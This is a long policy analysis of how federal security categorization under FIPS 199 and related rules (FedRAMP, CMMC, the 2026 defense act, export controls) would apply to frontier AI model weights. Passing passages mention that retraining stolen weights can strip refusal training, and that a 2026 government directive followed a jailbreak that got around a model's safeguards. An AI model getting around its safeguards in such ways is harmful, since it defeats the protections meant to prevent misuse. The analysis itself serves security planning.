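# Rating frontier AI model weights under FIPS 199

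## Federal security categorization and the terms it uses

Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199) is the standard United States federal agencies use to rate their information and computer systems by the harm a security failure would do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, published it in February 2004. An agency gives each kind of information it holds three separate ratings of low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm if outsiders see it, if someone alters or destroys it, and if the people who need it cannot get it. The ratings determine which security measures the agency has to start from. The standard is binding on federal agencies and applies to private firms mainly when they run systems on an agency's behalf.

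NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) gives worked examples for a public website, a police investigation, routine office records, contract bids and the control system of a power plant. The weights of a frontier AI model (a model at or near the highest general capability of its time) are a newer kind of asset. Because NIST wrote its definitions for other things, rating the weights depends heavily on the exact wording of those definitions.

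### Model weights

The AI models behind current chatbots are very large mathematical functions. A model's output for a given input depends on its internal numbers, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of these or more. The developer sets the numbers through training, in which software runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are the model weights.

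Model weights are stored in ordinary files. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model takes months and many specialized chips, while copying its weights takes hours. The software that runs the model is small compared with the weights, and versions of it are public. Anyone who has the files, a description of the model's architecture and enough suitable hardware can therefore run the model without the developer. They can also train it further on data they choose, which can undo the developer's training to refuse dangerous requests.

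A developer that sells access to a model over the internet does not give customers the weights. Customers send text and get text back, and the developer can block a request, close an account, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. These measures work only on copies the developer runs, so they have no effect on a stolen copy running on the thief's machines. Because the theft leaves the original in place, the developer may not notice it for some time.

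An administrator can often change a stolen password or revoke a stolen encryption key so that it gives the thief no new access. Stolen model weights can't be revoked this way because the numbers themselves are what is valuable. Training a replacement doesn't affect the stolen model. Courts can order deletion and police can seize a computer, but neither can establish how many other copies exist. Similarly, if a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and later removes the download page, the copies already downloaded still work. A stolen copy becomes less valuable as newer models overtake it, but it keeps all its abilities.

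### From statute to security controls

FIPS 199 is one link in a chain of documents, and a rating means little without the rest of them. In logical order (the dates do not quite follow it) they are these:

- The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, or FISMA, which Congress revised in 2014, requires every agency to run an information security program and directs NIST to write the standards and guidelines for it.
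- FIPS 199 (2004) defines the three properties that need protecting and the tests for a low, moderate or high rating.
- Special Publication (SP) 800-60 helps agencies apply those tests: Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, sort federal information into named types and recommend a starting rating for each, the provisional impact level, which the agency then reviews and adjusts.
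- FIPS 200, published as NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), converts a system's ratings into one overall level and sets minimum requirements in seventeen areas, among them access control, personnel security and incident response.
- SP 800-53, in its current fifth revision NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalog of individual safeguards, or controls, against dangers that range from human error to foreign intelligence services; a companion volume, SP 800-53B, assigns controls from it to three baselines, the starting sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.
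- The Risk Management Framework, which NIST sets out in SP 800-37, puts all of this into a working cycle.

These documents are not equally binding. A FIPS is mandatory for the agencies it covers, and FISMA has no provision for waivers, as NIST points out in FIPS 200. Special Publications are guidance, but SP 800-53 is a partial exception because agencies must use controls from its catalog to meet the requirements in FIPS 200. They must start from the baseline that matches the system's level and then adapt it.

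Stine and colleagues (2008) describe a risk management cycle with six steps. The agency categorizes the system, selects controls, puts them in place, assesses whether they work, has a senior official authorize the system to operate, and then monitors it. The current edition of SP 800-37 adds a preparation step at the start. Stine and colleagues treat categorization as the key step because every later one depends on it, including how much effort goes into testing. Rating a system too high wastes money and staff, while rating it too low leaves something important exposed. They advise reviewing the rating at least every three years, and sooner if the system or the work it supports changes significantly.

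Much of this chain is old, and its core has not changed. The document history on NIST's page for FIPS 199 lists only the final version of February 2004. NIST's *News & Updates* shows no revision of FIPS 199 or FIPS 200 among its items for 2025 or among those posted between June 25 and October 22, 2026. In *NIST Updates*, an April briefing to federal security staff, Takamura (2026) listed four forthcoming publications and did not include either standard.

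One of the four was a new edition of SP 800-60 Volume 2, which lists the information types and their provisional levels. An early working draft of the revision, NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), covered privacy at greater length and proposed a new list of information types that did not yet have provisional levels. The draft still took its objectives and impact levels from FIPS 199. NIST updates SP 800-53 more often and issued Release 5.2.0 on August 27, 2025. Anyone rating model weights in late 2026 therefore uses definitions from 2004 to choose among controls that NIST updated in 2025.

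### The three security objectives

FISMA lists three properties of information that security is supposed to preserve, which NIST calls security objectives. NIST uses the statute's definition of each one and adds what counts as losing it.

Confidentiality means keeping to the authorized limits on who may see information, including personal and proprietary information, and it is lost when information is disclosed without authorization. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and it is lost when information is modified or destroyed without authorization. Integrity also includes authenticity (the information comes from its stated source) and non-repudiation (the source cannot later deny providing it). Availability means timely and reliable access to information, and it is lost when access or use is disrupted.

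An intruder who copies a model's weights causes a loss of confidentiality, even if all of the developer's systems keep working. An intruder who replaces the weights with a subtly altered version causes a loss of integrity. Ransomware that locks the servers so that the model cannot run causes a loss of availability. Destruction is by definition a loss of integrity, but deleting the only copy of a model also makes it unavailable, so one act can count under two objectives.

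### Low, moderate and high

For each objective, the organization asks what effect a loss "could be expected to" have on its operations, its assets or individuals. The impact is low if the expected effect is limited, moderate if it is serious, and high if it is severe or catastrophic. These adjectives are imprecise, so NIST gives four examples of harm for each level.

| Harm to | Low (limited) | Moderate (serious) | High (severe or catastrophic) |
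|---|---|---|---|
| The mission | The organization still performs its primary functions, but noticeably less effectively | The organization still performs its primary functions, but significantly less effectively | The organization cannot perform one or more of its primary functions |
| Assets | Minor damage | Significant damage | Major damage |
| Finances | Minor loss | Significant loss | Major loss |
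| Individuals | Minor harm | Significant harm, without loss of life or serious life-threatening injury | Severe or catastrophic harm involving loss of life or serious life-threatening injury |

FIPS 199 joins its four examples of each impact level with "or", so meeting one is enough. A leak that causes a death is high-impact even if it costs the agency almost nothing. Most of the definitions require judgment, because NIST gives no dollar figures and a loss that would be major for a small office might be minor for the Department of Defense. The line between moderate and high harm to individuals is fixed, because only high includes death or serious life-threatening injury. The text does not limit "individuals" to the organization's own staff or clients, and a footnote counts the loss of legally protected privacy as a harm to them. NIST also requires organizations to apply the definitions in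 the context of their own work and "the overall national interest".

The three ratings together make up the security category, SC for short, which NIST writes in a fixed form:

SC = {(confidentiality, x), (integrity, y), (availability, z)}

Each of x, y and z is low, moderate or high. Only confidentiality can also be "not applicable", for public information. A category applies to an information type, which is a named class of information such as medical, proprietary or investigative information. A computer system also has a category. For each objective, its level is the highest among the information types it holds, a rule called the high water mark.

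One of NIST's examples is a law enforcement organization that manages extremely sensitive investigative information. Its managers judge the impact of a loss of confidentiality to be high and the other two moderate:

SC investigative information = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

NIST does not give the managers' reasons, but they are easy to infer. A leaked file could identify an informant, who could then be killed, which meets the test in the last row of the table. A corrupted or unreachable file would more likely slow the case down. NIST's example of public information on a web server is rated not applicable for confidentiality and moderate for both integrity and availability. The two types of information therefore match on integrity and availability but are at opposite ends of the scale for confidentiality, which a single overall grade for each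 would hide.

### Likelihood and existing safeguards

Stine and colleagues explain that FIPS 199 categories are based on how much harm a compromise would be expected to cause, not on how likely the compromise is. They add that the assessment of impact is generally independent of the mechanisms an organization uses to reduce the consequences. A "high" rating therefore does not mean that an attack is likely or that defenses are weak, as it suggests in everyday use.

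Suppose two companies hold equally capable models. One keeps the weights on an isolated, guarded network, and the other keeps them on a shared drive that every employee can open. The second company is far more likely to have its weights stolen, but both get the same confidentiality rating because a thief would get the same thing from either. Similarly, a well-tested backup would shorten an outage, but the organization generally rates availability as if the backup did not exist.

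The rating does not account for existing safeguards because organizations use it to select safeguards. If good safeguards could lower the rating, a well-protected system would require fewer of them, and the organization would have a documented case for removing the protections that had lowered the rating.

The exclusion of probability has a limit, though, and for model weights the limit matters a great deal. One can think of the risk from theft as a product:

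risk = P(theft) × (harm expected if the theft happens)

FIPS 199 gives no such formula, but it rates the harm expected if a loss occurs and leaves out the probability of the loss. That harm is also uncertain, because a stolen file causes harm only if someone uses it successfully. Under the phrase "could be expected to", the organization must judge which consequences are realistic after a loss, but NIST does not state how likely a consequence must be to count. The path from disclosure to death is longer and much less certain for model weights than for an informant's name, so two careful people could agree on every definition above and still rate the same weights differently.

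Likelihood enters later in the process, when organizations assess risk and NIST tells them to combine the categories with information about threats and vulnerabilities. In the steps that Stine and colleagues describe, an agency adds to its initial set of controls based on specific threats, costs and local conditions. The authorizing official, the senior person who signs off on the system, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. However, Stine and colleagues do not fully separate likelihood from impact. They list "elevated or targeted threat activities" among the changes that may call for a fresh look at a categorization, although strictly speaking these should affect the likelihood of a compromise and not its impact.

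## Who would have to rate model weights, and under which rules

A developer that keeps its own model on its own servers normally has no duty to rate the weights under FIPS 199. The standard is mandatory for information within the federal government and for federal information systems, including those that contractors run for an agency. A developer's training cluster serves the developer, and selling the finished model to an agency doesn't by itself make the cluster a federal information system.

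NIST also excluded classified information and national security systems, which follow a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253. FIPS 199 would therefore not cover a copy of a model that an intelligence agency runs on a classified network. Private companies that are part of the country's critical infrastructure "may consider" using the standard.

A developer's weights could still receive a federal rating, or something like one, in several ways, which differ in what gets rated and who takes responsibility for the result.

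### An agency with its own copy

An agency has its own copy of a model's weights if it downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) or if a developer installs a closed model on the agency's servers. The weights are then information within the federal government, and FIPS 199 applies to them as it does to the agency's other files. Under SP 800-37, the system and information owners prepare the rating, and the authorizing official approves it without the developer's signature.

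For an unmodified open-weight model, the confidentiality rating would be "not applicable", because the weights are already public. The agency would still have to rate integrity and availability. The confidentiality rating could change if the agency trains the model further on its own records. The new weights are not public, and because language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, a leak of the weights could also leak the records.

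Recent Pentagon rules may make government copies of model weights more common. Guidance that took effect on September 8, 2026 bars staff from entering non-public information into generative AI services unless the services run on the department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Running a service on those systems generally requires a copy of the weights there. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* makes mission and system owners responsible for setting security objectives as early as possible. If their system is a national security system, they would do this under CNSSI 1253, not FIPS 199.

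### A hosted model under FedRAMP

An agency that uses a model over the internet sends text to the provider's servers and has no copy of the weights, so the federal rules for cloud services apply. The main program under those rules is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets many agencies rely on one security assessment of a service.

FedRAMP used to name its baselines Low, Moderate and High, after the FIPS 199 levels. According to *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, by the consultancy Elevate, the program's 2026 rules replaced these names with letters. Class B covers the old Low baseline, Class C the old Moderate and Class D the old High, while Class A is a new, time-limited pilot tier. An agency still has to rate its own information under FIPS 199 to know which class of service it needs.

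The agency also makes the final decision. FedRAMP follows the statute in defining an authorization package as the essential information an agency can use to decide whether to authorize a system. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE FedRAMP Amplification Guidance* (2025), for example, nobody in the department may complete a purchase of a cloud service until a designated authorizing official has reviewed the FedRAMP authorization and approved the service for operation or use. That official accepts the risk of the department using the service, which is much narrower than the risk of someone stealing the model.

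A FedRAMP rating mainly reflects the agency's data. An agency that uses a hosted model to draft public notices could accept a service at the lowest baseline, while one that uses the same model to summarize files on informants would need the highest, even though the weights are identical.

FedRAMP's minimum assessment scope includes a rule called "Identify Information Resources", which essentially covers any resource that handles federal customer data or is likely to affect that data's security. Weights meet the second condition because someone who altered them could corrupt the answers an agency receives. Someone who only copied them, however, would not expose any agency's data.

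FIPS 199 gives some basis for counting the weights. Read literally, the high water mark would count the developer's weights alongside the agency's data, because the provider's system holds both. However, NIST separates information from programs and does not require a separate rating for running programs, because it assumes the information already gives the worst case. Weights are hard to place because a computer stores them as data but uses them much like a program. An assessor who treats them as part of the program would leave them out of the rating. An assessor who treats them as system information, like password files and encryption keys, would protect them to the level of the most sensitive user information, so the agency's data would again set their level.

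NIST's power plant example suggests how an agency could go further. The plant's managers first rated the confidentiality of their control system as low, based on the information it held. They then raised the rating to moderate because disclosure of system-level information or processing functions could do more harm than the first rating implied. An agency could raise the rating of a hosted model in the same way, citing the weights and the "overall national interest" that NIST tells organizations to consider. The standard permits this, but nothing requires it, and an agency that only rents access has little reason to think about what a thief could do with the model.

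A Class D certification would still give the weights some protection, because the access controls and monitoring around the service would also cover the copy inside it. They wouldn't necessarily cover the copies on the developer's research and training clusters, and a thief could steal one of those instead.

### Controlled unclassified information

The government labels unclassified information as controlled unclassified information, or CUI, when a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting it. The regulation that governs CUI, 32 CFR Part 2002, sets its confidentiality impact under FIPS 199 at moderate or above. The regulation excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems, unless that information came from an agency or was created for one.

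This exclusion covers most frontier weights. A developer that trains a model for itself, with its own money, doesn't create CUI, even if the model could do more harm than most documents that carry the label. But weights that a developer trains for an agency under contract, or trains further on an agency's CUI, could plausibly qualify, and the agency would decide whether they do.

The Defense Department checks how contractors protect such information through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program with three levels. According to *CMMC Goes Live*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, the program office behind a contract sets the level based on the sensitivity of the information and the risk of the contract. A company representative, called the affirming official, confirms every year that the company's systems comply. Contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf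 items are exempt, so a standard subscription to a commercial model might fall outside the program.

CUI usually requires Level 2, which consists of 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171, a publication about protecting CUI on systems the government does not run. The contractor confirms that it meets these requirements, which are already set for moderate confidentiality, and does not prepare its own FIPS 199 rating. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC* points out that a false confirmation can expose the contractor to liability under the False Claims Act.

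On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, which was due to begin on November 10, over concern that the cost would drive companies out of defense work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reported that the department was still enforcing SP 800-171. Under a September 3 memo, contracting officers are to remove requirements for outside assessments but keep self-assessments and the underlying duties, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

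At a House hearing on November 18, small contractors complained that the government marks CUI inconsistently, according to MeriTalk. One manufacturer said that engineering drawings can't be neatly divided into sensitive and ordinary parts. Model weights would be a harder case, because no method removes what a model learned from one document as reliably as redaction removes a paragraph.

### Contract clauses and the 2026 defense act

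A contract can impose duties that FIPS 199 does not. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued a clause for purchases of large language models on September 28, 2026, effective October 19. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies if "Government Data" will go into the model or come out of it. The main contractor is responsible even if another company controls the underlying model, and must pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle the data.

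The clause exempts certain internal contractor systems that the government will neither receive nor access. It is meant to protect what the government puts into a model and gets out of it, so it mostly doesn't cover a developer's weights. The contracting officer has some say over whether the clause applies, but nobody signs an impact rating for the model.

Congress addressed model weights much more directly in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, which took effect on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI the department acquires and to require contractors to follow it. The definition of the covered technology explicitly includes model weights, along with source code, training data and other components. A "covered entity" is any company that develops,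 deploys, stores or hosts the technology under an agreement with the department, so weights on a contractor's own servers appear to be covered.

Section 1513 also differs from FedRAMP in requiring security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". Under this test, a highly capable model needs strong protection even if the department only uses it to summarize routine memos.

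The connection to FIPS 199 is indirect. Congress told the department to draw, where feasible, on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-60 and SP 800-53, and to build on frameworks such as CMMC. It did not mention FIPS 199 or require a low, moderate or high rating. The strictest tier must offer protection similar to that required for national security systems, which FIPS 199 excludes. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so the final requirements may not be strict.

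Section 1513 applies to a model's weights only if the developer has an agreement with the Pentagon, however capable the model is. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Military Times, June 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had no part in the Pentagon's recent deals. The company had refused to allow unrestricted use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

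Outsiders can't easily tell how far the framework has progressed. The department owed Congress an update within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Elevate's guide, written after that date, describes the framework as still under development, with no implementation deadline. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a companion provision, required a broader security policy for the department's AI and a report by August 31. The suspension of CMMC Phase 2 adds to the uncertainty because the framework is supposed to extend CMMC.

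Congress didn't specify who would sign off on protection for the weights. If the department follows the CMMC model, a program office would set the required level and a company official would confirm compliance. The required level would be an official judgment about how much protection a contractor's weights need, although it might never be expressed as a FIPS 199 category.

### Export rules and the Fable 5 directive

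The federal government has directly regulated commercial model weights only through export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued an interim final rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. BIS said the rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models.

The main threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the exceptions. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could export controlled weights without a license, except to countries under an arms embargo. Companies could store the most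 advanced weights abroad only under strict security conditions. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for three paragraphs of its data-center requirements.

These tests differ from those in FIPS 199. The export rule is based on how much computing went into a model, who holds it and where it is going. It accounts for the harm a theft would cause only insofar as computing power is a stand-in for capability. An exporter would decide whether the rule covered its weights, and BIS would rule on any license application, but neither would have to record an impact level.

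Commerce never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A replacement reached the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, but Commerce withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded on May 12 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had only begun to rescind the rule, so it "remains legally in effect" and in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury said companies have to make risk-based decisions about compliance. A developer with weights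 in a foreign data center is therefore still legally subject to the rule's security conditions, although Commerce has told its staff not to enforce them.

A month after GAO's decision, the government used its export powers much more abruptly. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)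 reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

Anthropic said the letter did not give details of the government's concern. The company understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It complied but argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. This is Anthropic's account of a letter that cited national security, so it doesn't show whether the government had stronger evidence.

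As Anthropic describes it, the directive covered who could use the models and didn't require anyone to rate the weights or store them in a particular way. But it shows that the government can treat foreign access to a commercial model as a national security matter without any FIPS 199 rating. An official who later had to rate similar weights could cite the directive as evidence about the "overall national interest", but the evidence would be weak because the government explained so little.

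By December 2026 Commerce had returned to regulating chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim rule of November 16 aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centers in other countries. The rule concerns access to computing power and does not address how American developers protect their weights.

### Voluntary adoption and pending bills

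A developer can also apply FIPS 199 voluntarily. The standard is public, and NIST is preparing overlays (ready-made adaptations of its security controls) for AI systems. The company would have to decide who acts as the authorizing official. A sensible choice would be a senior executive who can delay a release or pay for better security, with the security team preparing the rating. But the company would be judging its own asset, and no outside official would have to approve the rating. It could count only its own losses from a theft and arrive at a lower rating than the public would want.

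Federal policy in 2026 leaned toward voluntary measures. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, rejected a licensing regime for AI development. The order also set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". Military Times reported that companies could volunteer to have the Defense Department scan their systems for vulnerabilities before release, and that a Pentagon official spoke of a 30-day examination. If government testers copied the weights onto their own systems, the agency would have to rate that copy unless it was classified or on a national security system. This requirement would not apply to the developer's original.

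Congress could still make some of this compulsory. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were trying to add chip export restrictions to the fiscal year 2027 defense act, which had not passed by December 1. They also describe a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI safety that would override only state AI laws less strict than itself. The changes they list include broader reporting of safety incidents and audits of AI systems that help build new models, but they don't mention a security rating for weights.

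## Choosing the information type for model weights

An agency with its own copy of the weights, or a developer that has adopted the standard voluntarily, starts rating them with the first two steps of SP 800-60. In step 1, the people responsible for the information, and for the work it supports, list every type of information the system takes in, stores, processes or outputs. In step 2, a security officer looks up each type in a catalog and records its provisional levels for confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the catalog has no suitable entry, the officer sets the levels directly from the FIPS 199 definitions.

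The second volume of SP 800-60, published in 2008, lists 177 information types, none for model weights. A rater can borrow the impact levels of a similar type or define a new one. Depending on which type they borrow, they can rate the same file's confidentiality impact as low or high before considering what a thief could do with it.

### How the catalog sorts information

Stine and colleagues took most of the types from the Business Reference Model, a list of government activities from the Office of Management and Budget. One hundred types cover agencies' missions and the ways they deliver services, such as air transportation, criminal apprehension and loan guarantees. The other 77 cover support work, such as budgeting, hiring and maintaining computers. Each type covers the information that goes with an activity, whatever its content or form.

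This suits most records because the harm from a leak depends on the activity. NIST's 2024 draft revision of the guide gives the example of three lists with the same fields, such as name, address and phone number. One covers newsletter subscribers, another covers people who have filed for retirement benefits, and the third covers people who work undercover in law enforcement, who could be killed if it leaked.

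Sorting by activity works less well for model weights. Suppose a health agency uses a frontier model to answer questions about benefits, and a defense laboratory uses the same model to study nerve agents. The two copies would fall under different entries, but stealing either one would give a thief the same model. Sorting by file format wouldn't help, because the weights of a spam filter and a frontier model are both files of numbers. The harm from a theft depends on what the model can do, which isn't a factor in the catalog.

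Stine and colleagues expected that some information would not fit the catalog, and they advise agencies to check for types it lacks. They describe the provisional levels as only a first step and say auditors should not use them as a definitive checklist.

### The nearest entries

Six entries come closest to model weights, either in what they cover or in the kind of harm they concern.

| Catalog entry | What it covers | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
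|---|---|---|---|---|
| System Development | In-house design and development of software | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Research and Development | Gathering data and developing new products, methods and ideas | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Scientific and Technological Research and Innovation | New knowledge as a goal in itself | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Intellectual Property Protection | Enforcement of intellectual property rights | Low | Low | Low |
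| Key Asset and Critical Infrastructure Protection | Finding and fixing weaknesses in vital facilities | High | High | High |
| Catastrophic Defense | Countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism | High | High | High |

System Development seems the natural choice because its definition roughly fits model weights, since a developer builds a model in-house and the result runs on a computer. Stine and colleagues rate its confidentiality low because this information is usually not very sensitive and goes to the system's users anyway. That reason suits a user manual but not the weights of a closed model, which the developer keeps while giving users the model's answers.

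Most entries also have special factors, circumstances that justify departing from the provisional level. System Development has none for confidentiality, so nothing prompts a rater to look beyond its provisional confidentiality level. Its integrity level fits weights better because Stine and colleagues tie it to the most sensitive information and processes associated with the system, and allow any level from low to high.

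The Research and Development information type fits model training fairly well. Its confidentiality level depends partly on how much a disclosure could help hostile institutions harm US government interests, which is close to the usual worry about stolen weights. The provisional level is still low, because agencies do much of this research with universities and intend to publish it. According to Stine and colleagues, disclosure of proprietary information or unpublished findings can justify a moderate level, and research on security measures or law enforcement tools can justify a high one in extreme cases, because adversaries might learn how to counter them.

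There is some tension in this entry, which recommends low for most government research but also describes most research and development information as proprietary. A closed frontier model is both proprietary and unpublished, so the entry supports a rating of at least moderate. A high rating is harder to justify, because the entry's example concerns an adversary who learns how to defeat a defensive tool, whereas someone who steals weights gains a tool to use.

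The entry for scientific and technological research could fit a model that a national laboratory trains for open science and plans to publish, but it fits a commercial model poorly. Stine and colleagues limit the entry to research with no specific link to another mission. The special factors they list raise the impact level no higher than moderate, in cases such as competition over grants or patents.

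The Intellectual Property Protection information type covers the enforcement of rights in inventions, designs and the like, so its information is mostly about cases and applications. Its low impact levels reflect how well an agency could continue that work after a leak. The name is misleading, and someone who saw only the name and levels in a table could easily think the official view is that intellectual property itself needs little protection.

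The two entries with high levels, by contrast, don't clearly describe model weights. Key Asset and Critical Infrastructure Protection is rated high for confidentiality, integrity and availability because a compromise could lead to catastrophic threats to infrastructure and human life. A capable enough frontier model might help someone list the weak points at a particular power station, but the model isn't itself such a list. If an agency uses a model to look for those weaknesses, the entry fits the findings more clearly than the model.

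Catastrophic Defense would cover a model that an agency trained to develop countermeasures. It would not cover a general-purpose model, even one capable enough in biology to help an attacker, because the entry is about defense. The reasoning behind its confidentiality level is a little odd. Stine and colleagues refer to agencies' ability to monitor terrorist groups and their sponsors, and they use the same words in the critical infrastructure entry, but neither entry is about monitoring terrorists.

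The entries that best match how a model is made therefore start at low confidentiality, while those that best match the feared consequences start at high. This gives a rater a lot of freedom. A manager who wanted to avoid the cost of strong controls could choose System Development, one who wanted a larger security budget could choose Catastrophic Defense, and both could cite a published government table. Research and Development fits best of the six, but only if the rater relies on its special factors and not on its provisional level.

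In other entries, special factors can raise a rating from low to high. Disaster Preparedness and Planning starts at low confidentiality, but Stine and colleagues recommend high if the information concerns critical infrastructure, large groups of people or key national assets and would be of direct use to terrorists. Logistics records also start at low and can rise to moderate or high where criminals could exploit them. In these cases the level depends on what an outsider would do with the information, so the catalog has precedent for counting misuse by a thief. Estimating the harm from stolen weights is part of the confidentiality rating itself.

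### The trade secret rule

In United States law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The unpublished weights of a commercial model would normally qualify. Stine and colleagues advise that systems holding trade secrets should generally be rated at least moderate for confidentiality. Their catalog repeats this rule under several entries with a starting rating of low, including Intellectual Property Protection, although there they write "moderate" without "at least".

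The rule rests on laws that forbid the unauthorized disclosure of trade secrets. Its two examples come from pesticide and drinking-water law, under which companies give information to regulators. An agency that leaked this information would break the law and probably make companies less willing to cooperate. Those laws don't stop a developer from publishing its own weights. The developer would still have a good case for rating them at least moderate, since losing exclusive use of a frontier model could easily cause a significant financial loss.

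The rule is mainly useful for setting a minimum. It excludes the low confidentiality rating that a closed model would get under System Development, but it doesn't help decide between moderate and high, because it concerns the secret's owner and not the people a thief might harm. A soft drink recipe and a model that could help someone build a weapon would both start at moderate. The rule also stops applying once the owner publishes the weights.

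### Information or program

A rater could try to avoid the catalog by arguing that weights are software. FIPS 199 exempts running programs from rating, on the assumption that the information on a system already gives the worst case. Stine and colleagues present the exemption as a simplification and accept that running programs could have their own ratings.

Model weights could reasonably be called a program, because they determine what the computer does with an input. The software that loads them is fairly generic, so most of the differences between models are in the weights. Few people would list a program, such as a spreadsheet application, among their information types.

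The case for calling weights information is stronger. The exemption covers programs only while they run, but weights are also stored as files, and a thief would often find them there. Even when the model is running, the program in the ordinary sense is the generic software that reads the weights from memory as numbers to multiply. FIPS 199 also lets an organization define its own information types, so it could define one for weights.

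More importantly, the assumption behind the exemption can fail for weights. A word processor is usually worth much less to a thief than the documents written with it, so rating the documents is enough. A frontier model's weights can be worth much more than the documents written with the model. Suppose a system holds routine letters, which are low for confidentiality, and the weights of a closed frontier model. If the weights were exempt, the system's confidentiality could be rated low based on the letters alone, even though a leak of the weights would be far worse than a leak of the letters.

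Weights might still fall within the catalog if they are called software. The System Development entry covers information about software that an organization builds for itself, and stored program files could plausibly go there. Calling weights software would therefore probably leave them with either no rating or a low confidentiality rating. A rater who is unsure should treat the weights as information. Doing so mistakenly would create some unnecessary paperwork, but mistakenly treating them as software could leave very valuable files without a rating of their own.

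### Defining a new type

Stine and colleagues let agencies add their own information types and override the catalog's provisional levels. They also added types where the Business Reference Model was insufficient: one for the Executive Office of the President, one for trade law enforcement and four for personal information.

NIST SP 800-60 also provides a catch-all type, General Information. Agencies are expected to keep a complete description of whatever they put in it. It would be a poor choice for weights because, in the power plant example, it contains routine administrative records rated low on all three security objectives, and someone reading a security plan would not guess that the same label covered a frontier model.

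In a footnote, Stine and colleagues warn that very broad categories make the guidance too general to be useful, while very narrow ones make it unwieldy and force constant changes. A new type called "model weights" would be too broad because it would group a spam filter with a frontier model, and a separate type for every model would be too narrow. A workable type might be "unpublished frontier model weights", which would cover every copy in any file format until the owner releases the weights to the public.

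The rater then applies the FIPS 199 definitions to each objective. For confidentiality, Stine and colleagues suggest three questions:

- How could a malicious adversary use the disclosed information to do limited, serious or severe harm to the agency's operations, its assets or individuals?
- How could the adversary use it to gain control of the agency's assets and then alter information, destroy it or deny service?
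- Would the disclosure violate laws, executive orders or agency regulations?

All three questions apply to weights. The harm question covers any harm a thief could do with the model. The question about control of assets applies because a thief could study a stolen copy at leisure to find inputs that make it misbehave, then try them on the agency's own copy. The legal question matters if the weights are a company's trade secret or export rules cover them.

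The advantage of this approach is that the rater has to describe an actual harm instead of copying a row from a table. The disadvantage is that two agencies that defined their own types could rate the same model differently, and Stine and colleagues wrote the guide partly so that agencies would assign levels consistently. A written record would make such differences easier to see. In the power plant example, the record has a short justification for each level the managers changed. A record for weights should also name the catalog entries the rater considered and explain why they didn't fit.

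On balance, a new information type is easier to defend than any of the six analogies. The catalog is still useful for checking the resulting rating. A rater who rates a closed frontier model low for confidentiality should be able to explain why it needs less protection than an ordinary trade secret.

### Versions of the same model

A developer has many versions of a model's weights. Stine and colleagues recommend evaluating each known variant of an information type and each way the system uses it. For weights, this could mean one information type with a separate line for each version whose impact levels might differ.

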